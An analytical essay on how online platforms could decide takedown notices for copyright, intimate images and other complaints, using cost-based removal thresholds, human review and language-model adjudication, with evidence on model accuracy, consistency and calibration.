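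These figures are weaker evidence of how platforms decide notices than they seem. They measure delay from when the material was posted, which may be months before anyone complains. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notification, so most of the delay probably comes before a claimant or a detection system finds the material. An AI adjudicator cannot shorten that part. The database also omits illegal material that no platform ever removed, and platforms cite their own rules instead of the law in more than 99% of decisions.

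The simulation probably overstates the benefit of fast removal, because real platforms don't delete every copy at once. It may understate the benefit of slow removal, at least on YouTube, where people search for old videos as well as scroll through new ones. A film that has been up for nine months can still be costing its owner sales. The model also counts every view equally, but a victim of NCII may care most about whether one particular person, such as her employer, sees the picture.

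Even so, the results suggest that how long a system can safely take to check a post depends on the post's age. An extra day of checking may let an hour-old post reach most of its audience, but it will usually change little for a year-old page. Truong and colleagues want immediate removal only for obvious cases, with more time for the rest. They do not recommend strict deadlines, because platforms that fear fines would remove lawful material.

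### "Remove first, because removal can be reversed"

Those who want an unsure platform to remove material can argue as follows:

1. An unsure platform will sometimes be wrong, whichever way it decides.
2. It can reverse a wrongful removal by restoring the material when the uploader objects.
3. It can't reverse a wrongful retention, because people have already seen the material and may have copied it.
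4. When one of two errors is unavoidable, it is better to risk the one that can be corrected.
5. So the platform should remove the material and wait for an objection.

EFF (2020), a digital-rights group, told a congressional committee that lawmakers added the counter-notice to US copyright law because they knew platforms might take down lawful material.

Most objections concern the second premise. A platform normally restores material only if somebody asks, and few people may do so. In Penney's survey, just 34% said they would contest a takedown they thought mistaken. Automattic (2017), the company behind WordPress.com, receives very few counter-notices and believes that fear of the consequences explains this better than the accuracy of the notices. The French survey is more encouraging, with 58% of blocked uploaders saying they had challenged the decision, but they were objecting to a platform's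 block and did not have to risk a lawsuit.

Material may also have lost its value by the time it is restored. According to research that Qiwei and colleagues cite, attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, while a counter-notice takes at least two weeks to work. One weekend, the television network Starz had Twitter remove tweets about a TorrentFreak article on pirated shows. A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review filed a counter-notice that Sunday and got no answer from Twitter, though copyright experts thought the article's screenshots were almost certainly fair use. Techdirt reported that false copyright notices also silenced activists in Tanzania before an election, when restoring their posts after the vote would have done them little good.

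Some effects of a removal remain after the content is restored. Strikes build up while an uploader waits for an answer, and if the platform closes the account, everything else on it is removed too. If a notice has made people post less, restoring one video does not make up for the posts they didn't write.

The third premise is weaker for some complaints than for others. For example, a court can order someone to pay for lost film sales. The argument therefore fits news worst and intimate images best, because intimate images do lasting harm and the public usually loses nothing if they are unavailable for a few days.

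### "Keep first, because speech is presumed lawful"

The opposing argument begins with the speaker:

1. Nobody has to prove that speech is lawful before publishing it.
2. A notice is an accusation, often without proof, and the platform rarely knows the facts behind it.
3. A claimant who is right can still go to court.
4. So the platform should leave the material up until a court has ruled.

The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that the First Amendment forbids the government from pressing internet companies into removing speech, even to protect copyright. That is an objection to laws that push platforms toward removal. A private company may still remove what it likes, so the First Amendment does not determine how it should decide a doubtful notice.

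The first premise also supports less than it appears to, because it concerns speech in general, while a platform deciding notices sees only speech that somebody has complained about. Most of the bulk requests that Urban and colleagues examined were well founded, so presuming that the material they target is lawful would usually be a mistake. The presumption makes more sense when individuals use copyright law to remove criticism.

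Victims of NCII object most strongly to the third premise. A lawsuit takes far longer than an image needs to spread, and the person responsible may be anonymous or abroad. Going to the police often doesn't help either. Of 320 clients who told the UK helpline they had gone to the police, 244 described a bad experience. Among the victims in Umbach and colleagues' survey who had reported the abuse, the most common motive was to get the imagery taken down, slightly ahead of punishing the perpetrator. X in effect did what this argument recommends when it left up all 25 images that the researchers had reported as non-consensual nudity. Anyone shown in a real image would have had to watch it stay up for three weeks.

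The victims' reply has a limit, because a false report can target an adult performer who consented to everything. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, Branum (2025), a free-expression advocate at the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticizes platforms for hiding their reporting forms and making distressed people create accounts to use them. Branum also warns that abusive requests could lead to the censorship of lawful sexual expression and discredit the law that victims rely on.

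As a third option, platforms can show doubtful material to fewer people while they check it. Truong and colleagues recommend this for borderline cases, and it may deter less speech than removal. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials, with 200,000 users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor, in which hiding offensive content did not change how people behaved. In an earlier Facebook study that it cites, users posted fewer similar comments after the company removed one of theirs and told them so, but not after it silently filtered one out. However, an uploader who doesn't know about a restriction can't contest it. Reduced visibility also doesn't suit every complaint. An intimate image remains available to anyone who has the link, and a news report hidden for its first two days has already lost most of its readers.

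## How the costs set the threshold for removal

The harm from wrongly removing or wrongly keeping material depends on what the material is, so neither "remove first" nor "keep first" suits every complaint. A platform can instead estimate how bad each error would be for a given kind of notice, and use those estimates to set how sure it must be before it removes anything.

### From two costs to one threshold

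Let *p* be the probability that a notice is well founded, given the information the system has about it. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful removal and *K* the cost of a wrongful retention, in the same unit, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing.

If the platform removes the material, the notice is unfounded with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If the platform leaves the material up, the expected cost is *pK*. Removal is the cheaper choice when

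(1 − *p*)*W* < *pK*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *K*), and dividing by *W* + *K* gives

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *K*)

The right-hand side is the removal threshold.

Suppose a film studio complains about a parody, and the platform thinks wrongly removing one parody is as bad as wrongly leaving up four infringing videos. Then *W* = 4, *K* = 1 and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. If the platform receives 100 such notices, each with a 60% chance of being well founded, granting them all would produce about 40 wrongful removals, at a total cost of 160. Refusing them all would produce about 60 wrongful retentions, at a total cost of 60, so the platform should refuse even though most of the claimants are right.

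For a reported intimate image, the platform might set the cost of a wrongful removal, *W*, at 1 and the cost of a wrongful retention, *K*, at 19, which gives a threshold of 0.05. Suppose it receives 100 reports, each with a 10% chance of being well founded. Refusing them all would leave up about ten images that should be removed, at a cost of about 190. Granting them all would take down about 90 lawful images, at a cost of about 90. The platform should therefore grant the reports, even though about nine in ten are unfounded.

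This result is standard in decision theory. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set it out for machine learning, using the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Ordinary learning methods aim to make as few errors as possible, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad and amounts to a threshold of 0.5. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same formula for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill.

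Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the threshold is still 0.80 when *W* = 40 and *K* = 10. The platform therefore has to decide only how many wrongful retentions would be as bad as one wrongful removal, without pricing a parody in dollars.

Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different starting points. A platform might count a parodist's lost audience as a cost of removing the video and then count the same audience again as a benefit of keeping it. That would double *W* to 8 and wrongly raise the threshold to 0.89. *W* should be the difference in cost between removing and keeping the same lawful video, and *K* the difference in cost between keeping and removing the same unlawful one.

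The costs can also vary from one notice to the next. In Elkan's banking example, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment grows with the payment's size. If an infringing copy does four times as much damage in the week of a film's release, *K* rises from 1 to 4 and the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A quick appeal that restores lawful material lowers *W* and therefore the threshold.

All of this assumes that *p* is accurate. If only 60% of the notices that a system rates at 0.9 are well founded, the system will remove parodies that it should have kept.

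### When a person can check

A platform can also pay a person to review the material. Suppose for now that reviewers are always right, so a review costs *h* whatever the value of *p*. Review is cheaper than leaving the material up when *pK* > *h*, which means *p* > *h*/*K*. It is cheaper than removing the material when (1 − *p*)*W* > *h*, which means *p* < 1 − *h*/*W*.

In the parody case, with *h* = 0.2, these limits mean that the system keeps the video when *p* is below 0.20, removes it when *p* is above 0.95 and otherwise sends it to a person. The upper limit is stricter than the old threshold of 0.80 because human review is now a better option than a risky removal.

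The idea of letting a program abstain goes back to Chow (1970), whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* describes the best rule for abstaining on doubtful cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes and equally bad errors. The program acts when the probability is above 1 − *c* or below *c* and abstains in between, where *c* is the cost of abstaining relative to an error. With *c* = 0.2, it abstains between 0.2 and 0.8. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the version with unequal costs that the parody case uses.

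Once review is available, the decision depends on how large *W* and *K* are compared with *h*, as well as on their ratio. If both are ten times larger and *h* stays at 0.2, the limits widen to 0.02 and 0.995. If both are very small, as with a pirated file that hardly anyone opens, review is never worthwhile. No notice is worth reviewing unless *h* is less than *WK*/(*W* + *K*), which is 0.8 in the parody case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even cost for a more elaborate way of abstaining.

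Yu and colleagues show that if reviewers cannot handle every notice between the limits, the platform should send them the ones with the largest expected saving. For a parody, a notice at 0.80 comes first, because deciding it automatically has an expected cost of 0.8 and a review that costs 0.2 therefore saves 0.6. A review saves only 0.3 for a notice at 0.5 and 0.2 for a notice at 0.9. Reviewers are thus most useful for notices near the removal threshold, which need not be near 0.5, where the system is least certain. Each extra review saves no more than the one before. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) instead sets the lower and upper limits so that the expected number of reviews stays within a budget.

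Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube sent their moderators home and relied more on software. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) reports that all three warned of more mistakes, and that early figures showed mostly extra removals. The companies could have left more harmful material up instead, but Douek, a legal scholar, thinks this would quickly have made the platforms unusable. In terms of the model, *h* had become so high that the review band closed, and the companies had to choose which error to prefer.

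### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers get some notices wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability *a*, whether or not the notice is well founded. Yu and colleagues add the expected cost of the reviewer's own errors, so that a review costs

*h* + (1 − *a*)(*pK* + (1 − *p*)*W*)

For the parody case, this narrows the range of notices that are worth sending to a person:

| Reviewer accuracy | Keep without review below | Remove without review above |
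|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.80 (no review) | 0.80 (no review) |

The range of notices worth sending to a reviewer narrows mostly at the low end, where a notice is probably unfounded. The system would have kept the parody without review, and a fallible reviewer might remove it.

A reviewer can be less accurate than the system and still be worth paying. At *p* = 0.80, automatic removal is right 80% of the time, but all its errors are wrongful removals, so its expected cost is 0.8. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time makes more errors, but most are wrongful retentions, which cost a quarter as much, so the expected cost is 0.6 including the fee. Yu and colleagues prove that if the platform cared only about accuracy, the reviewer would have to be more accurate than the system on the notices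 the system passes on. In their experiment, the reviewer had to be about 93% accurate to break even.

The formula overestimates some reviewers because it assumes they err equally often on good and bad notices. A tired reviewer who grants every notice makes every possible wrongful removal and no wrongful retentions. Sending a notice to that reviewer has the same result as automatic removal but adds the cost of the review.

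An experiment by Yu and colleagues on river temperatures shows how review can go wrong. A program predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon on a given day, and experts could check its predictions. A missed warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. An automatic threshold with no review cost 0.596 per day. One hand-made rule sent 74.8% of days to experts and caught 93.2% of the program's errors, but it cost 1.244 per day, about twice as much as the automatic threshold. Chow's rule, which used only the program's own confidence, sent 31% of days to experts and cost 0.416 per day.

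The researchers also trained a richer model to predict when the program was wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the program's confidence did, but it cost 0.567 per day. Because missing a warm day had such a high cost, the model had to recognize error risks of around 1%, and it had to learn this from only 1,195 examples. Intimate images create the same difficulty, because a threshold of 0.05 works only if the system can tell a 3% chance from a 7% chance. For a parody, it hardly matters whether the chance is 3% or 20%.

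### Hiding, holding and other milder measures

The harm done by material awaiting review depends on who sees it in the meantime. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), a study of how to order review queues, treats this harm as proportional to the number of views an item collects while it waits, which nobody can predict perfectly. The platform can stop the views by hiding the material during the review, but then lawful material is also unavailable until the review ends.

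The removal formula also covers whether to hide material during the review, with *W* as the cost of hiding lawful material for that time and *K* as the cost of leaving unlawful material up. If the cost of hiding a lawful intimate image is 0.1, and an unlawful one left up does a quarter of its total harm during the review, or 4.75, the platform should hide the image whenever *p* is above 0.1/4.85, or about 0.02. For a new report that its subject calls defamatory, the cost of hiding might be half of *W* = 4, or 2, and the cost of leaving it up half of *K* = 1, or 0.5. The threshold is then 2/2.5, or 0.80, so the report should usually stay up while someone checks it.

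Hiding the intimate image during the check makes human review worthwhile in more cases. If the image stays up, review is worthwhile only when *p* is between about 0.014 and 0.14. Above that, the platform does better to remove the image at once without review. If the platform hides the image first, review is worthwhile up to about 0.78. Adult performers benefit most, because a person now checks reports that the system would otherwise have granted.

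Platforms can also choose measures milder than removal. Douek lists labels, warning screens, limits on sharing, withdrawal of advertising and blocking in particular countries, and notes that platforms have more remedies to choose from than governments traditionally had. Under the principle of proportionality, which most constitutional systems outside the United States use to settle conflicts between rights, a restriction on speech should go no further than its purpose requires.

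To compare such a measure with removal, let *u* be its cost when the notice is unfounded and *v* the harm it leaves in place when the notice is well founded. Its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*u* + *pv*. For some values of *p* it beats both keeping and removing the material, provided that

*u*/*W* + *v*/*K* < 1

The measure is worth including as an option if the share of the removal cost it imposes and the share of the retention harm it leaves add up to less than one.

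Suppose the parody earns advertising revenue, and the platform can hold the money until the dispute ends. The video stays up, so a wrong decision only delays the parodist's payment, at a cost of, say, *u* = 0.5. If the studio was right, it gets the money but still loses some viewers, at a cost of, say, *v* = 0.3. Holding the money is better than leaving the video alone when *p* is above 0.42, and better than removing it when *p* is below 0.92. At *p* = 0.80, where keeping and removing the video have the same expected cost, holding the money lowers that cost from 0.80 to 0.34. A perfect review, at a cost of 0.2, would still be better, so holding the money is most useful for notices that reviewers can't reach.

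A label saying that the subject disputes a news report does the reporter little harm, but many readers will believe the accusation anyway. If the label imposes a tenth of *W* and leaves four-fifths of *K*, the shares add up to 0.9 and the label is barely worth using. The same label is useless on an intimate image because it leaves all of the harm in place. Labels can also mislead readers, as in research Douek cites where marking some false stories made unmarked ones look truer.

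Blocking in one country helps when *p* differs between countries, as it does for the novel whose author died in 1960. The platform can then apply the threshold separately in each country.

Milder measures, such as holding revenue or adding a label, don't always satisfy the law. Section 512 requires a platform that wants its protection to remove or block the material.

### Whether the costs can share a scale

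Many people will object that a parodist's lost audience and a studio's lost sales can't be measured in the same unit, let alone a victim's humiliation and a performer's income. Justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek thinks the objection is overstated but accepts that platforms are badly placed to do the weighing, because they have commercial interests and no special competence in public morals or public health.

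An argument in *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), a study of how strong evidence in court should be, suggests that platforms can't avoid the problem by refusing to weigh the costs. If cases differ only in the probability that the claim is right, a court that finds for the claimant in one case must, to be consistent, do the same in every case with a higher probability. If it finds against the claimant in another, it must do the same in every case with a lower probability. Further decisions narrow the gap until a single cutoff remains. Any platform that treats similar notices alike therefore has a threshold, even an unwritten one, and that threshold implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. A platform whose threshold for removing parodies is 0.5 treats wrongful removal and wrongful retention as equally bad.

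A platform can often decide notices without an exact cost ratio, which the argument doesn't establish. If people disagree about whether wrongly removing a parody is twice or eight times as bad as wrongly keeping an infringing video, the threshold lies somewhere between a 0.67 and a 0.89 probability of infringement. They would all keep a video at 0.4 and remove one at 0.95. The disagreement affects only notices between 0.67 and 0.89, and the platform can send those to human reviewers first.

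Courts have long made similar choices. In ordinary US civil cases, the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not, and judges have often justified this by saying that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Kaplow calculates that requiring 75% gives a wrong finding against the defendant three times the weight of a wrong finding for the defendant. Requiring 95%, which some people loosely associate with proof beyond reasonable doubt, gives it 19 times the weight. The 0.05 threshold for intimate images reverses the 95% ratio, giving wrongful retention 19 times the weight of wrongful removal. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that even the civil standard makes more sense as a ratio of probabilities than as a fixed 0.5. The removal rule can also be written as a ratio, with the system removing content when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *W*/*K*.

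A takedown is more like an injunction, a court order that forbids future conduct, than an award of damages. Kaplow points out that US courts deciding on injunctions consider the hardship to each side as well as how likely the claim is to be valid. Similarly, an examiner should demand more certainty before licensing someone to drive hazardous cargo than before licensing an ordinary driver. When a decision also punishes past conduct, as strikes and account closures do, it may deter other people from wrongdoing or frighten them out of doing lawful things. A platform that attaches these penalties to its removals should therefore include in *W* the lawful posts that they discourage, and in *K* the infringements that they deter.

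### Whether rights are costs to trade

A deeper objection is that lawful speech is a right, and a right is no longer a right if it can be outweighed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this argument about rights in general. Douek calls the version that shaped early platforms "posts-as-trumps", in which each post is judged on its own merits rather than by a calculation across all posts.

Douek replies that large platforms can't work this way because they make so many decisions that some are bound to be wrong. According to Douek, no legal system guarantees "a right to an accurate decision," and burdens of proof have always distributed errors. First Amendment law also distributes errors, by tolerating almost no wrongful suppression. Douek draws on Mike Ananny's *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that describes probability as a largely invisible logic behind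 how people think about free speech.

Both sides can have rights, and this is a better defence of weighing costs than the fact that errors are inevitable, which does not prove that a platform may choose them by adding up costs. The woman in an intimate image has a right to privacy, and treating the uploader's right as a trump gives hers no weight. If *W* is infinite, the threshold is 1 and the platform never removes anything about which it has the slightest doubt. If *K* is infinite, the threshold is 0 and the platform grants every notice that has any chance of being right. At most one of the two rights can be a trump, and few people would accept the results of either choice. Someone who values speech very highly can still use the formula with a large *W*, and Douek stresses that balancing does not dictate how much weight speech should get.

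The objection keeps some force where the threshold is very low, because it is uncomfortable to knowingly take down 90 lawful images to reach ten unlawful ones, even if the arithmetic favors it. A platform can limit such errors by capping the rate of each kind instead of weighing one kind against the other. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) does this for hate speech. Its system allows each post, flags it or sends it for review. The researchers chose the two cutoffs that needed the fewest reviews while keeping both kinds of automatic error under fixed limits, with the stricter limit on hateful posts that the system let through. A platform could similarly promise that its system will wrongly remove no more than 1% of the lawful material that notices target. A cap still implies a relative weight for the two errors, because at some point the platform will have to leave up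 more unlawful material, or pay for more reviews, to stay under it. But it guarantees uploaders a maximum rate of wrongful removal, which a ratio of weights does not.

### Who the averages hide

Suppose that a removal costs 90 out of every 100 parodists 1 each, and costs the other ten 31 each because they live on the income from their videos. The average is 4, so the threshold is 0.80 for everyone. If a notice has *p* = 0.9, the platform then removes the video even when its maker depends on it, although the right threshold for that person would be 31/32, or about 0.97. For the other 90, the right threshold would be 0.5. The platform can fix this by using separate costs where it can tell the groups apart, for instance because an account earns regular income or is one strike from closure. Where it can't, using the average will do the most harm to people whose circumstances are unusual.

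The probabilities can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* set cutoffs on clean English and applied them unchanged to Tamil and to code-mixed text, in which people switch between languages. It measured how often the decision flipped between the clean and mixed versions of the same post. A platform that tunes its system on notices about English-language material takes a similar risk with material in other languages. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proves that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class, which worked better on satellite and other remote-sensing images.

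Error rates can also become an excuse. In 2020 Facebook left up an event page on which a militia group asked people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake." Users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all event reports that day. An overall error rate would count this as one wrong decision among thousands. Douek uses the case to argue that accepting some errors should lead to questions about the system that made them, and that outsiders need information about that system to ask those questions.

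### What happens when claimants learn the ratio

If a platform announces a low threshold for intimate images, dishonest claimants learn that a notice in that category is more likely to succeed. Kaplow makes the general point that a standard of proof affects which cases people bring, so a platform setting a threshold has to account for how it will change the notices people send.

The effect can harm the people the low threshold was meant to protect. Suppose that 100 people report intimate images without any supporting evidence, and 30 of the reports are genuine. With *p* = 0.30, the platform removes all the images. Word spreads, and 900 false reports arrive that look the same. Now *p* is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the platform keeps everything up, including the 30 genuine images. Keeping everything up costs 570, whereas removing everything would cost 970.

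Keeping the ratio secret would help only for a while, because anyone who sends many notices can see which ones succeed and estimate the threshold. Secrecy would also prevent uploaders and victims from checking whether the platform follows its own policy. Companies can be open about thresholds even for very serious material. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, offered its customers a tool that compares uploads with known images of child sexual abuse. It explained publicly that a strict matching threshold would miss altered copies, while a loose one would produce false matches that waste investigators' time, and it let each customer choose the threshold.

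Human review is a better defense. In the flooded example, checking all 1,000 reports would cost 200, and hiding the images during review would add about 97 for the 970 lawful ones. The total is about half the cost of leaving everything up. Review fails if false reports arrive faster than people can read them, or if the abuser only wanted the images hidden for a few hours. Raising *W* for this kind of notice would not help, because it would raise the threshold for genuine victims too. The platform needs evidence that separates victims from abusers, such as the history of the account that sent the report or proof that the sender is the person shown.

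## What an AI system can judge from a notice

A removal threshold of 0.80 protects parodists only if about 80% of the notices the system rates at 0.80 are well founded. Software can answer some of the questions behind that rating easily and others badly, and it has no evidence for the rest.

### Checkable facts, missing facts and legal judgments

This table sorts the main questions by what would answer them:

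| Complaint | Facts a system can check | Facts it usually lacks | Legal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Does the page exist? Does the file match the claimant's work? | Does the uploader have a license? Does the claimant own the work? | Is the use fair, for instance as parody? |
| Intimate image | Does the image match an earlier report? | Did the person shown consent? Is the sender that person? | Does the image meet the legal definition? |
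| Trademark | Does the listing use the name or logo? | Are the goods genuine? | Is the use likely to confuse buyers? |
| Defamation | Does the article name the complainant? | Is the accusation true? | Is it a statement of fact or an opinion? |
| Personal data | Does a search for the name bring up the page? | Has the person's situation changed since? | Is the page still newsworthy? |

Better matching software makes fewer mistakes about copies, and a better language model may judge parody more accurately. But no model can check a license it hasn't seen. The platform has to ask someone who has the license, or estimate how often a license exists in similar cases.

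A copyright notice is well founded only if every answer favors the claimant, so a system should multiply their probabilities. Suppose it is 99% sure that a video copies a film, 97% sure that the claimant owns the film, 95% sure that the uploader has no license, and 70% sure that the use is not fair, with each figure assuming that the earlier points are true. The probability that the notice is well founded is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.64. Certainty on the first three points would raise it only to 0.70, still below the 0.80 threshold for a parody. A platform that treated the 99% match score as the probability that the notice was well founded would remove the video.

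### Fair use and the dancing toddler

In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her young children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy." Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had an employee search YouTube for his songs every day. The employee checked whether a song was recognizable, filled a significant part of the video or was its focus. He put Lenz's video on a list of more than 200 that Universal asked YouTube to remove. Universal rejected her first counter-notice because it lacked the required statement about perjury. YouTube restored the video about six weeks after taking it down.

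In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, nobody disputed that Lenz's video used a Prince song or that Universal owned the rights. The Universal employee who reviewed the video had answered these factual questions correctly, but the company's guidelines never mentioned fair use. The Ninth Circuit held that claimants must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. It did not decide whether the video was fair use.

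US law lists four factors for deciding that question, and software can handle some more easily than others:

- **The purpose and character of the use.** A system has to understand what the uploader was doing, such as mocking a song or just playing it.
- **The nature of the copyrighted work.** A system can usually tell a song from a technical manual.
- **The amount used.** A matching system can measure this, though a court also asks how important the copied part is.
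- **The effect on the market for the work.** This depends on sales and licensing, about which the notice and the page usually contain nothing.

In court, the alleged infringer has to prove fair use. A platform deciding a notice has usually heard nothing from the uploader, so it shouldn't treat that silence as a sign that the uploader has no defense.

The Ninth Circuit's first opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) suggested that algorithms could be a "valid and good faith middle ground" for claimants with too much material to check. A program could pick out videos that consist almost entirely of one work and match it in both picture and sound, and people could review the rest. The judges removed this passage when they amended the opinion in March 2016, so it is not the law. The method is still a sensible way to sort cases, since copying an entire film leaves little room for a fair use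 defense. Lenz had filmed her own footage, so the picture would not have matched and a person would have reviewed her video.

### A language model with 209 fair use cases

Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to give a language model the law it would need for harder cases. Their prototype, meant for uploaders who want to contest a takedown, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents and passes the most relevant ones to the model. The collection contains 209 US fair use cases from 1976 to 2025. The researchers used a language model to extract the passages on the facts, each of the four fair use factors and the conclusion, and they linked the cases by court and citation.

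The prototype ranks cases by a weighted sum of three scores: how closely the case's wording resembles the question, how much other influential opinions cite it, and the rank of the court. An ordinary search uses only the first. Gemini Flash 2.0 then analyzes each retrieved case factor by factor and drafts an assessment of the user's dispute.

The researchers compared the two searches on 20 real copyright complaints that no court had resolved. On scales from 0 to 1, the ordinary search found cases that averaged 0.753 for similarity and 0.026 for citations. The structured search, which weighted similarity, citations and court rank equally, averaged 0.521 for similarity and 0.213 for citations. That weighting almost guaranteed a higher citation score. The researchers acknowledge that less similar cases might make the analysis worse.

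The evaluation did not test whether the model's conclusions about fair use were right, and the 20 complaints were unresolved, so they provided no outcomes to check against. The citation score also favors older cases, so it undervalues *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a major Supreme Court decision from 2023. The prototype sometimes draws overconfident conclusions from vague descriptions, which is a serious weakness for a platform because most notices contain few facts.

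Supplying the law may not be enough either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) asked models to detect undisclosed advertising and found that adding more legal text did not consistently improve their answers. A platform can at least test a model on cases with known answers before relying on it. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) did this with GPT-5-nano, which rated the similarity of texts for a study of infringement under EU copyright law. The researchers built 50 pairs of texts with expected scores, and their main analysis used only the rating methods whose results came close to those scores. The check was limited, since each method was tested on only five pairs.

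### How often models decide correctly

Nobody seems to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 in which language models decided real takedown notices and researchers checked the answers. The closest is a test on domain-name disputes, in which a trademark owner asks a panel of the World Intellectual Property Organization to transfer a web address from the person who registered it. For *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) collected 3,681 such disputes from 2021 and kept the 351 in which the registrant had formally replied. The trademark owner had won 66.7% of these.

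Three small models read a summary of the facts and both sides' arguments, without the outcome, and picked the stronger party. GPT-4o-mini did best, with 73% correct when the prompt told it to assess each argument first. Always picking the trademark owner would have been correct 67% of the time. Mistral-7B almost always did this, picking the registrant in only two disputes.

Llama-3-8B, which had the best balance between the two sides, was 72% accurate but ruled for only 31% of the registrants who had won. These figures imply that it decided against about 81 of the 117 winning registrants and about 18 of the 234 winning trademark owners. A platform that followed its verdicts would have made more than four wrongful removals for every wrongful retention. Larger, newer models may not lean this way. But the models tested were given both sides' arguments, whereas a system deciding a takedown notice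 usually has only the claimant's.

Whether a model flags too much or too little can also depend on the type of content. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared models with the moderation service of the social network Bluesky and found agreement on 84% to 98% of posts. On posts that the service and two researchers all labeled the same way, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones but wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the others. They almost never wrongly flagged a post as intolerant or threatening, but most missed a much larger share of intolerant and threatening posts than of rude ones. A platform should therefore measure both errors separately for each kind of complaint.

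High agreement may also reflect an easy set of cases. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities, found that models did worse on cases that moderators had disputed. For some of these, there may be no agreed answer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators chose the better decision on posts where two models disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

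### Whether the same notice gets the same answer

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on US appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. They asked three models each question 20 times, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave different answers to the same question for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the models had weighed the arguments.

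None of the three models agreed with the courts more than 54% of the time, but they agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, so a majority vote among several models would make decisions more consistent without necessarily making them more accurate. All three models are now old, and the questions were deliberately hard.

Inconsistent decisions also favor claimants who resend their notices. If a model grants a particular notice 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, a claimant who sends it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The platform can prevent this by storing its first decision and applying it to identical notices, but this doesn't help if the claimant rewords the notice or the platform switches models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models grading answers agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time and with each other 76% of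 the time.

### When a stated 0.8 means 0.8

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the outcomes. In this invented example, it gives each of four ratings to 100 notices of a familiar kind and 100 of a new kind:

| Stated probability | Well founded, familiar kind | Well founded, new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| 0.85 | 85 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| 0.60 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
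| 0.30 | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Researchers often summarize the mismatch with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share, weighted by the number of cases. It is 0 for the familiar notices and about 0.21 for the new ones.

With a threshold of 0.80, the system removes the material in the top two rows. For familiar notices, this causes 20 wrongful removals. If each is four times as bad as a wrongful retention, together they are as bad as 80 wrongful retentions, whereas leaving the material up would have caused 180. For new notices, the same threshold causes 75 wrongful removals, which are as bad as 300 wrongful retentions, whereas leaving the material up would have caused 125. The system still ranks the new notices in the right order, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal the problem.

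Real models make errors of this size. Saka (2026) asked two models to predict from the facts of 200 cases whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation (*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*). The calibration error was 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.21 for GPT-5.5. A simple program that used only word frequencies ranked the cases about as well as either model. Saka works for a legal AI company, but the results do not favor the more elaborate product designs that the paper tests.

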